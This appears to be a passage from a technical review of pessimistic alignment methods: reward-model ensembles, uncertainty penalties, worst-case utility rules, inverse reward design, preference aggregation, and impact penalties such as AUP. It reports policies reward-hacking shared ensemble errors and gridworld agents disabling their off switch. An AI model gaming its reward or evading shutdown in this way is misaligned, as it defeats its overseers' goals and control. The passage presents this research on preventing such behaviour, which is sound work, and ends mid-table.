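Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about the shape of a distribution's tail. With five models, even the variance has a relative error of about 71%. The exact formula also tends to give too high a value when computed from a few models. A developer who follows their advice could limit the damage by never letting the value fall below the lowest score.

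### How well it works

Ensembles help. Eisenstein and colleagues had reward models pick the best of several candidate summaries, and used a larger reward model to compare the picks with the original model's summaries. Picks by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models that shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from separate pretraining runs raised it to 90%.

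The case for the pessimistic rules over the plain mean is weaker. Coste and colleagues found that these rules reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors, but their preference labels were synthetic. With human labels, Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for combining five judges, with 32 candidate answers to each school mathematics problem, and none reliably beat the mean. Their test could easily have missed a real difference, because the model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems. It was still sensitive enough to show that averaging the five judges improved the selected answers by 2.8 percentage points over using one.

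Pessimism doesn't require an ensemble. Yu and colleagues' method, called caution, uses a single reward model to measure how unusual an answer is. They train a smaller network to predict the frozen reward model's intermediate features on typical answers. The squared prediction error is the uncertainty α in the score r̂ − λα. This error is small for answers like those in the training set and larger for unusual ones.

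Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems. They then tested best-of-N on GSM8K, on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks from outside mathematics. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote the candidates. With 512 candidates per problem, the selected answers were correct this often:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
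|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Caution almost removed the decline on GSM8K, where accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 candidates. But on the other two tests, agents did better by ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer. The reward model was evidently so unreliable there that giving its score any weight did harm, and subtracting a penalty undoes only part of that harm.

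The penalty also has to be fairly heavy. On GSM8K, final accuracy was 72.5% when the penalty had 20% of the weight and 81.0% when it had 80%. A predictor that fits the features more closely doesn't necessarily work better, because it may also predict the features of odd answers well. Predicting the features of a random network, as earlier work on curiosity did, never raised final accuracy above 74.9%.

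Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to make the following quantity small:

(score of the best of n answers − score of a reference answer) + w · (error on the human comparisons)

At each step, PET draws n answers, finds the one with the highest current score, and lowers that score relative to the reference answer's. A second term in the objective keeps the reward model consistent with the annotators' comparisons, so a high score can fall far only if few comparisons support it.

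Xu and colleagues tested PET with a model of about one billion parameters that summarizes online posts. A larger language model judged each summary against one written by a person. Picking the best of 64 summaries with the ordinary reward model won 32.0% of these comparisons, and picking with the pessimistic one won 39.2%. They also trained policies by reinforcement learning, with and without the usual KL penalty:

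| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed. The policy trained on the pessimistic one improved, even though its KL divergence from the starting policy was 114, about ten times as large as with the penalty. Combining the penalty with the pessimistic reward model was too cautious and lowered performance by almost five points.

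The best result with each reward model was nearly the same, at 40.2% and 40.8%, so for summaries PET could replace the KL penalty but did little better. It did better on a movie-review task, where 98.3% of its outputs had the desired positive sentiment, compared with 91.8% for ordinary training with the penalty. The theoretical guarantee for PET assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, and it applies only to comparisons with policies that the preference data covers well.

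Banerjee and colleagues change how far the policy may move rather than adjusting the scores. Ordinary training penalizes departures from the policy's starting point at the same rate for every answer. Their variance-aware method multiplies that rate by the variance of the answer's score, so the policy stays close to its starting point where the scores are uncertain. In their example with three options, the worst option has a very noisy estimate. 39% of the time, optimizing the estimates alone does worse than picking at random. Taking the variances into account reduces this to 0.15%.

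In their main experiments, they trained 80 policies with each method, in seven combinations of language model and reward source. In one combination, ten reward models scored the outputs of the small language model GPT-2, and a larger reward model served as the truth. The share of policies that ended up worse than the starting point fell from 29% to 5%, while the average true reward did not differ significantly. In the other six combinations, the drop in that share ranged from large (36% to 7%) to small (48% to 41%).

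In those six, however, a language model gave a range for each score. The training reward was a random draw from that range and the "true" reward was the midpoint of that range, so the errors averaged zero by construction, as the paper's theory assumes. Only the GPT-2 experiment could have revealed a systematic error, and only if the larger reward model didn't share it.

The paper also gives a formula for the optimal policy, in which an answer's probability depends on its score divided by its variance. The formula can't be right in general, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the optimization problem unchanged but changes the policy the formula gives when variances differ. The experiments don't depend on the formula, because they optimize the penalized objective directly.

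### Errors the whole ensemble shares

Pessimism based on disagreement applies no penalty when the models agree. Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which policies exploited every model in an ensemble. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its answers became lists, compared with only 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summarizers trained for quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied twice as much text from the source. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which makes the summaries harder to get wrong but less useful.

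The same thing happens when language models are the judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the combined verdict of several evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but late in training, accuracy on GSM8K fell while the reward kept rising. The model had found patterns of bad reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed.

Adding reward models to an ensemble removes only the errors they don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that gains on a proxy carry over to the true reward if the two are close on the base model's outputs, and derives how quickly averaging reward models brings the proxy closer to the true reward. If every model makes the same error on an answer, that error remains in full under the mean, the minimum and the variance rule.

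Searching over more candidates increases the overestimate of the chosen answer, but slowly. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v log K), apart from a constant offset, where K is the number of candidates and v is the variance of the ensemble's average error.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows how often a whole panel can make the same mistake. Nine language models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, on 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Taking the most pessimistic judge's verdict wouldn't help with those 51 items, because no judge got them right.

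Using models from separate pretraining runs reduces the overlap, as the summary results suggest, but pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. All five exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues describe persisted even with such models.

### Disagreement that doesn't track error

Even when models do disagree, the size of the disagreement may be a poor guide to the size of the error. If an ensemble understates every variance by a factor of four, the developer can correct this by making λ four times as large. But no single λ can correct an ensemble that is well calibrated on familiar answers and overconfident on unfamiliar ones, as ensembles often are. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where optimization takes the policy.

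Some of the problem comes from the labels. Hahami and colleagues note that standard training records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label, which loses the information about which comparisons were close. They suggest collecting degrees of preference and training with the Brier score, a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. This should improve calibration on the kinds of answers people have judged. To check whether the calibration holds for the optimized policy's own outputs, a developer would still need fresh human judgements of those outputs.

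### Good answers that look unusual

Pessimism can also make an agent reject good answers when the doubt is unfounded. In the worked example, suppose the disputed answer is truly worth either 2 or −2. It is then better than the rival on average unless the chance of −2 exceeds 37.5%. Two of the ten reward models score it low, which suggests a chance of about 20%. An agent that accepts this estimate should pick the disputed answer, but an agent using the exact formula rejects it for any β below about 2.4. Rejecting it is reasonable only if the low-scoring models are more likely to be right than their share of the ensemble suggests, or if a bad answer does more damage than its score implies.

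Methods that penalize unfamiliarity are especially prone to this, because an answer can be unusual without being bad. Yu and colleagues describe a wrong answer to a problem about laundry that the reward model ranked near the top of 1,000 candidates. Adding a penalty for unfamiliarity dropped it to 996th. But the answer probably looked unfamiliar because it left out the required line with the final result, and the penalty did not depend on whether the arithmetic was correct. On GSM8K, familiar formatting accompanies correct answers often enough for the penalty to help, but a correct solution by a new method could be penalized in the same way.

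How a method measures unusualness affects how many good answers it loses. A KL penalty compares the probabilities of words, so it penalizes harmless changes of phrasing as well as changes of substance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, then uses the model's internal features to measure how far an answer is from the original model's answers. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were far away by this measure, while normal answers stayed close. Penalizing this distance leaves the policy free to reword its answers. The paper also uses the share of outlying answers as a warning, so that a developer can stop training when it rises. But the method can identify a departure as harmless only if the reward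 model has learned which features matter, so it shares the reward model's blind spots.

### What the method takes on trust

All these methods treat the annotators' judgements as the right target. They protect against a reward model that predicts those judgements badly, and the experiments test that protection. GSM8K has an answer key, and in PET's movie-review test, the same language model produced the preference labels and graded the results, so those preference labels could not be wrong about the target.

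Two of the exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found show the difference. Lists were equally common in the answers annotators preferred and those they rejected, so the reward models' bias toward lists didn't reflect the annotators' choices. Better pessimism could in principle catch that error. The annotators did slightly prefer longer summaries, and the policy took that preference much further. If they preferred length only because a long summary looks thorough at a glance, part of the error is in their judgements, as with the stolen restaurant table, and penalising uncertainty about the reward model won't remove that part.

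## Pessimism about human preferences: worst case over what people might want

The reward models in an ensemble are all trained to predict the same human judgements. An agent that is unsure what people want needs a set of utility functions instead. Each function represents one thing people might want by giving better outcomes higher numbers. A pessimistic agent can score each plan under every function and judge the plan by its lowest score.

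### Minimax over utility functions

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this rule for building an AI that does little damage when nobody is sure which utility function is right. Taylor calls it minimax, but it is the worst-case (maximin) rule applied to utility functions. The agent chooses the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over v in V of E[v(X) | O; π]

Here V is the set of candidate utility functions, X is the outcome, and O is the information about the world that the designers give the agent at the start. E is the ordinary average over what might happen.

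Taylor also requires every function in V to have an expected value of zero at the status quo, meaning what would happen if the agent shut down immediately. Shutting down therefore always scores zero, and the agent will not choose a plan that lowers the expected value of any function in V.

The rule needs some convention like this because utility functions, like scores learned from comparisons, have no natural zero or unit. Shifting or rescaling one leaves the preferences it represents unchanged but can change what a worst-case agent does, as in this invented example:

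| Plan | v₁ | v₂ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent picks B. If we subtract 10 from every value of v₁, A's lowest value is −6 and B's is −8, so the agent picks A. The values of v₂ no longer affect the choice, because v₁ is now lower for every option. If we instead divide v₁ by ten, A's lowest value is 0.4 and B's is 0.2, so the agent again picks A.

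Fixing the zero at the status quo solves the first problem but not the second. Rescaling can't turn a gain into a loss, so it doesn't affect which plans are worse than shutting down, but it does affect which of the acceptable plans the agent prefers. The agent will tend to put most of its effort into a function that is hard to raise above zero. Finding the zero also takes some work, because it depends on what people would do without the agent, including whether they would build a better agent.

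A set that contains both v and −v can stop the agent from acting. Suppose someone may want the office either warmer or cooler. Any change to the thermostat lowers one of the two functions, so no plan has a worst case above zero, and shutting down is as good as any other plan. The agent also loses its reason to do unrelated good. If a third function measures the health of the office plants, watering them raises that function but leaves the lowest value at zero, so watering only ties with doing nothing.

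Taylor considers adding a small bonus, ε times the expected value of a best-guess utility function u. With ε = 0.1, the agent will accept a plan that raises u by 10 as long as no candidate utility function falls by more than 1. The bonus lets the agent act again while limiting the loss under any candidate. But if the agent later learns that u was wrong, it may try to raise the functions it has lowered, when its designers would prefer that it stop.

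### When a worst-case agent can learn

A worst-case agent can sometimes learn what people want without starting from any probabilities. In Taylor's example there are two candidate functions and three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Value under v₁ | Value under v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 5 |
| x₃ | 3 | 3 |

With no further information, the agent chooses the compromise x₃, which guarantees 3. Now suppose it will first see a signal that points to the right function 75% of the time. Whether v₁ or v₂ is right, following the signal gives the agent 5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. This guarantees an expected value of 3.75, so the agent prefers following the signal to choosing the compromise. The same is true for any signal that is right more than 60% of the time.

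The calculation works because the agent chooses its policy before it sees the signal. Suppose the signal is already part of O and points to v₁. Both functions are still in the set, and the agent has no probabilities to update. Outcome x₁ is worth 5 or 0 and x₃ is worth 3 either way, so the agent goes back to the compromise. Later observations don't help either if O already determines them, because they will be the same whichever function is right.

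Designers could keep O small, but this weakens the safety guarantee, which holds only on average over the worlds that O allows. Suppose people have seen a coin land heads and O leaves this out. The agent could adopt a policy of serving v₁ at v₂'s expense after heads and doing the reverse after tails. Both functions gain on average, yet people already know that v₂ will lose. So the designers want O to contain everything they know, but then the agent has little left to learn. Taylor saw no clear way to resolve this.

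An agent that maximizes expected value doesn't have this problem. If it starts at 50–50 and the signal points to v₁, it gives v₁ a probability of 75% and values x₁ at 3.75, no matter when the signal arrives. But somebody has to supply the starting probabilities.

### Armstrong's case for expected value

People often object to expected value because it can ignore a wish that is almost as likely as the favourite. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that this can be the right thing to do. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize it.)

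Armstrong imagines a robot that can move between a left, a middle and a right square. It earns one point for each turn in the square its owner has in mind, which is the left one with probability 50.1% and the right one with probability 49.9%. To maximize expected value, the robot goes left and stays there. Although that seems unfair to the other possibility, an owner who wants the right square should endorse the policy before learning which square the robot will find more probable. If each square is equally likely to be the more probable one, the owner can expect half of all turns to earn a point. If the robot shuttles back and forth instead, only a quarter of its turns do, because it spends half its time in the middle. The owner would still regret the policy on hearing the figure of 49.9%.

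Taylor's rule wouldn't recommend shuttling either. A worst-case robot that is allowed to randomize would toss a coin and stay on whichever side came up. Over 100 turns, ignoring the first move, it would average 50 points instead of 50.1, so pessimism barely lowers its score here.

The argument for expected value depends on several conditions, which Armstrong sets out. The first, which he thinks is the hardest to ensure, is that the true function is among the candidates and doesn't get an unfairly low probability. A learning process that favours simple functions will probably violate this, since what people want is complicated. A worst-case rule ignores probabilities, so it would help if the true function were in the set with too little probability, but not if the function were missing.

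The functions must also be on comparable scales. A function with 1% probability and values up to 1,000 can add 10 to a plan's expected value, while one with 99% probability and values up to 10 can add only 9.9. An expected-value agent would then prioritize the function that is almost certainly wrong. Rescaling the functions to a common range prevents this, but every standard method introduces some distortion.

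Finally, the agent must account for diminishing returns. Some friendship and some fun is better than twice as much friendship and no fun. In a variant of the robot example, the next turn in a square where the robot has already spent n turns is worth 1/(log n + 1). Armstrong points out that the robot will then keep returning to both squares, whatever the probabilities, but it may take a very long time to do so. Returns therefore have to diminish quite sharply to protect an unlikely preference. Leaving aside the cost of crossing, a robot that puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of the left square should try the right one after about eight turns. At 99 to 1, it should wait for about 10⁴² turns.

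If a good compromise exists, the agent may find it without pessimism. Armstrong adds a square worth 0.7 points per turn under the left-hand wish and 0.5 under the right-hand one. Its expected value is about 0.6, which is higher than the 0.501 for staying on the left.

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments on Armstrong's post that the argument assumes the robot can't learn what its owner wants. If it can, optimizing the most likely or the average reward function without learning more is almost always worse. Over 100 turns, a robot that spends one turn asking earns nearly 100 points, compared with about 50 if it goes left without asking. Armstrong agreed that an agent in a learning process shouldn't act as if it weren't in one. The objection applies equally to a robot that plans for the worst case and tosses a coin when it could have asked.

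### Inverse reward design

A worst-case agent also needs a way to decide which wishes belong in the set. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) infer them from the reward function a designer wrote, which they treat as evidence of what the designer meant and interpret in light of the environment the designer had in mind. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and tests it on maps of grass and dirt without considering lava.

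Their model assumes that a designer who really wants w will probably write a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the training environment M:

P(proxy | w, M) ∝ exp(β · expected value under w of the behaviour the proxy produces in M)

The number β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w. Since the training maps contain no lava, a reward function that heavily penalizes lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it, so the agent can't tell which the designer meant. It samples reward functions according to their probabilities and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across the samples, which usually leads around the lava.

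The zero-point problem also arises here. If the features that determine reward are measured relative to those of a particular action, that action scores zero under every sampled function, so the agent will choose it unless an alternative is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and measuring rewards relative to the average features from training worked best. They suspect this is because their test maps resembled the training maps. They also found it more robust to take the worst case separately at each step. A single sampled function then has to capture the danger of only one kind of terrain rather than every kind at once.

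The experiments used training maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass and test maps that were 5% lava, and measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. When the robot had a sensor reading for each terrain, the method reliably avoided lava that the proxy did not cover. It also avoided lava that resembled the target on one sensor and grass on another. It still worked when the robot received only 50 raw numbers per square and the designer had fitted the proxy to those numbers. It did noticeably worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the designer based the proxy on those labels. The labels are not a linear function of the raw numbers, which made it harder for the agent to find a weighted sum of the numbers that matched the behaviour the proxy produced.

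The method avoids anything unfamiliar, even something good, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give as an example. It also requires that at least one of the possible reward functions reasonably approximate the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, for example, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what the designer wanted.

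*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines this kind of caution with questions to the designer. The agent shows several reward functions, and a simulated person picks the one that works best in each of a batch of grid worlds. The agent identified the true reward function after one to six queries, depending on the batches. Until then, the cautious planner took very safe routes and earned much less reward, a failure that Liampas calls blindness to success. The loss nearly vanished once the agent knew the true reward function. This supports Shah's point, although real people would answer less reliably than a simulation that knows the true reward.

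### Worst case within a distance of the proxy

Another way to build the set is to include every reward function close enough to the proxy. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure closeness as an angle. They describe a policy by a list η of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward function R is a list with the same number of entries, and the policy's expected reward is the dot product of η and R. After removing differences that can't affect how R ranks policies, they include every reward function within an angle θ of the proxy, all scaled to the same magnitude |R|.

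The policy's lowest value over this set is

|R| · (η∥ cos θ − η⊥ sin θ)

where η∥ is the part of η that points along the proxy and η⊥ is the size of the rest. The agent gets credit for what the proxy rewards, and pays for everything else distinctive about its behaviour. Suppose policy A has η∥ = 10 and η⊥ = 12, while policy B has 8 and 4, and |R| = 1. The proxy prefers A. At θ = 10° the worst-case values are 7.8 for A and 7.2 for B, so a pessimistic agent still prefers A. At θ = 30° they are 2.7 and 4.9, and it switches to B.

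Karwowski and colleagues proved that training on an equivalent objective gives the best worst case, but in their experiments they tested a simpler method based on the same set. It trains on the proxy and stops as soon as further training could lower the reward under any function in the set. They ran about 30,000 combinations of small environments and proxies. With ordinary training, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment. The losses were uneven, and in randomly generated environments the average was 10% but the median was about 0.1%.

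The guarantee holds only if the true reward lies within the angle θ. Otherwise, early stopping can do as badly as ordinary training. If θ is too large, the agent stops too soon. Developers could estimate θ by having experts evaluate a sample of behaviour, but the estimate would only be as good as those evaluations.

A later method, from Liu, Sun and Zheng's *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), does train against the worst case. It considers every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r, measured on the behaviour of a reference policy, and gives each one a mean of zero and a variance of one under that policy. The reference policy therefore has the same role as shutting down does for Taylor, and the common variance fixes the scale. With r = cos θ, the objective has the same form as the formula above. It is r times the proxy reward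 minus √(1 − r²) times a measure of how far the agent has departed from the reference policy in ways the proxy doesn't reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method in five environments, including traffic control, pandemic policy and language-model training. It achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier method that optimizes a single proxy and penalizes departures from the reference policy. True reward is a more informative comparison, because the new method directly optimizes worst-case return, and on true reward it was only competitive. They also tried a narrower set, in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features. This helped when the features were the right ones, but the advantage shrank when the true reward depended on others. They had no principled way to choose r either, so they searched for the value with the best worst-case return, which ranged from 0.3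 to 0.9 across environments.

### Disagreement between people

So far the candidate functions have been guesses about what one person or designer wants. At most one of them is right, and the others matter only because the agent can't rule them out. If the functions belong to different people, they are all right. Collecting more information won't shrink the set, and each function represents someone with a claim on the outcome. The agent can't tell which situation it is in from variance between annotators alone.

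Suppose V contains 100 functions, and a plan is worth 10 under 99 of them and −1 under the last. If the functions are equally likely guesses about one person's preferences, Taylor's agent turns down a 99% chance of a large gain because of a 1% chance of a small loss. That is very cautious, and asking the person would settle it. If the functions belong to 100 people, the agent gives one person a veto over a plan the other 99 want. A veto can be right, for instance when the plan would demolish that person's house, but the agent would also give one to someone who mildly dislikes the new office carpet. And if the agent relies on what people report, anyone can block a plan by claiming it would make them worse off.

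A less strict rule gives large losses extra weight without letting every small loss block an action. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, transform each value before adding them up. One of their functions turns a gain x into log(x + 1) and a loss into 1 − exp(−x), where x is negative. If one person gains 5 and another loses 1, the total is about +0.07, so the agent just accepts. If the loss is 2, the total is about −4.6, so it refuses. Smith and colleagues suggest such rules because a strict worst-case rule may become too inflexible with dozens of objectives. In a task where an agent delivers bottles that break if dropped, an agent using this function learned faster than one using an earlier method based on thresholds. But the two objectives were delivering bottles and avoiding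 breakages, so the test doesn't show whether people would find the trade-offs fair.

Averaging has the opposite fault. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that training on one averaged objective systematically under-serves minorities. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with film reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short ones and didn't care about tone. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. The paper also proves a lower bound on the gap between a single reward and what a distinctive group wants, and this bound grows as the group's share of the population shrinks.

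Their alternative is to sort annotators into groups, learn a reward model for each, and train the language model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. This gives the veto to a group instead of an individual. But *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that the method served a minority worse as its share of the annotators fell. A small group's reward model has few comparisons to learn from, so training meant to protect the group may optimize a poor estimate of what it wants.

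When people don't have to share an outcome, the agent may not need to compromise. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give an example in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* with two equally common types of user and two responses, where each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any way of choosing that ignores the user's type gives an average value of 1/2. An agent that can tell the types apart can give everyone their favourite, which raises the average to 1. Brodkey and colleagues tested a method of this kind on people's ratings of four coffees. For each group, they divided the value of the best single policy for that group by the value the group actually got, so lower is better. The ratio for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a standard method that treats everyone alike.

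Unlike a chatbot's coffee recommendations, an office thermostat can't be set differently for each person, so somebody has to decide whether to maximize the average benefit, limit the harm to any one person, or protect the worst-off. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that several such rules, including the utilitarian and harm-bounded ones, optimize different objectives over the same set of possible effects on people.

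## Impact penalties: guarding against wishes nobody stated

A worst-case agent protects only the wishes in its set of candidates, and designers leave most wishes out without noticing. Someone who asks a robot to carry a box across a room doesn't think to mention the vase in its path. An impact penalty covers such omissions by lowering an action's score according to how much the action changes the world, whatever the change is.

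In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain the premise by splitting the ideal reward into two parts. One covers the task, which designers can describe fairly well because they built the agent to do it. The other covers how the agent should treat everything else, which nobody can write down in full. But people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is likely to spoil something. Penalizing change is therefore a coarse substitute for the missing part of the reward.

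### How to measure change

Most impact penalties have the form

score = stated reward − λ · d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline is the default course of action, often doing nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state of the world is from the state the baseline would have produced, and λ sets how much that distance counts.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable penalty weight λ, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

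The simplest choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so after breaking one vase the agent can break ninety-nine more for free. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues propose instead, counts how much the agent has cut off:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

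Here R(x; s) is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to get from x to s, and zero if it can't get there. With γ = 1, d is the share of all states that the agent could have reached under the baseline but now can't. Pushing a box into a corner cuts off every state in which the box is somewhere else, so the penalty is larger than for pushing the box aside, even if neither move is fully reversible.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that need have nothing to do with the task. Their method is attainable utility preservation, or AUP. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect under that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's score is

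R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose a robot tidying a workshop gets a reward of 0.3 for throwing out a jar of screws. Its auxiliary goals are building shelves and polishing the floor, and each is worth 5 if the robot does nothing. Without the screws, the shelves are worth only 1, while the floor is still worth 5. The scaled penalty is the total change in value divided by the total value if the robot does nothing, or 4/10 = 0.4. At λ = 1, throwing out the jar scores 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Doing nothing scores 0, so the robot keeps the jar. At λ = 0.5, throwing it out scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the robot does it.

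Now suppose the robot's world model wrongly predicts that the robot can get the screws back from the bin next week. The predicted value of the shelves stays at 5, so the penalty is zero and the robot throws out the jar no matter how large λ is.

Dividing by the baseline total makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary goals, but not of their zero point. If a constant bonus raises every value in the example by 5, the change is still 4 but the total is 20. The penalty falls to 0.2, and the robot acts even at λ = 1. Turner and colleagues also allow dividing by the penalty for some mild reference action, which avoids this problem because the constant cancels when one value is subtracted from another.

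Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues chose to penalize gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve any goal, so disabling the switch counts as a gain. An agent penalized only for losses can disable the switch without penalty.

### Choosing the baseline

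The starting state is an obvious baseline for an impact penalty, but using it can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid-world sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, so agents whose penalties compared reachability or attainable utility with the starting state took the dish off the belt.

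Another option is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. This leads to offsetting, in which the agent undoes what it has achieved. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

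*Conservative Agency* introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with skipping that one action. The agent is penalized for the rescue once and gains nothing by reversing it. But comparing only the next step misses delayed effects. A vase dropped from a tall building is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing. So the agent has to simulate doing nothing for a while after each option and compare the results.

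*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which even this goes wrong. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

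### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds. The agent saw only the task reward, and the experimenters separately recorded whether it caused a side effect.

| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedging a crate in a corner | fails | passes | passes |
| Bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes |
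| Disabling its off switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | passes | fails | passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes |

Each auxiliary goal gave every state a random reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so none of them encoded a preference about crates or people. Five such goals were enough in the crate world, probably because a crate stuck in a corner changes what the agent can achieve under almost any goal.

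The comparison is weaker evidence about reachability itself, because the relative-reachability agent used the older inaction baseline and was penalized only for losses of reachability. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with AUP's design choices. The AUP agent also planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, and a version without a model disabled the off switch.

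The penalty also applies to reaching the goal. In these worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The scaled penalty is then exactly 1 and the task reward is 1, so reaching the goal scores 1 − λ. For any λ above 1, that score is negative, so the agent never reaches the goal.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, tested whether AUP preserves an agent's ability to pursue goals it was never given. They let agents act for ten steps, then scored how well each could pursue a newly revealed objective. Over 1,000 random objectives, AUP beat an ordinary agent 78% of the time in the crate world, but only 49% of the time in the world with the person. They could not explain the difference. AUP outscored the ordinary agent by 472 points on an objective that penalized wedging the crate, and trailed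 it by only 2 points on the opposite objective.

The same paper shows that keeping options open can be right even for an agent that maximizes expected value. Suppose the designer reveals the true objective with probability p at each step. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing

R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) · average of [V(baseline state) − V(s)]

while discounting the future by an extra factor of 1 − p per step. R̄ is the average reward over the possible objectives, and V is the most the agent could achieve under each one. The factor p/(1 − p) has the role of λ. It is 1/9 if the chance of correction is 10% per step, and 1 if the chance is 50%. An agent that will never learn the true objective gains nothing by keeping its options open. Unlike AUP, this formula gives credit for gains, and the paper does not derive AUP from it.

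### Larger environments

The test worlds in *Conservative Agency* had dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules and a careless agent destroys fragile green patterns. *SafeLife 1.0* concluded that impact measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then made AUP work there with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network to compress random views of the game into one number and used that number as the reward. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

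| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Task reward |
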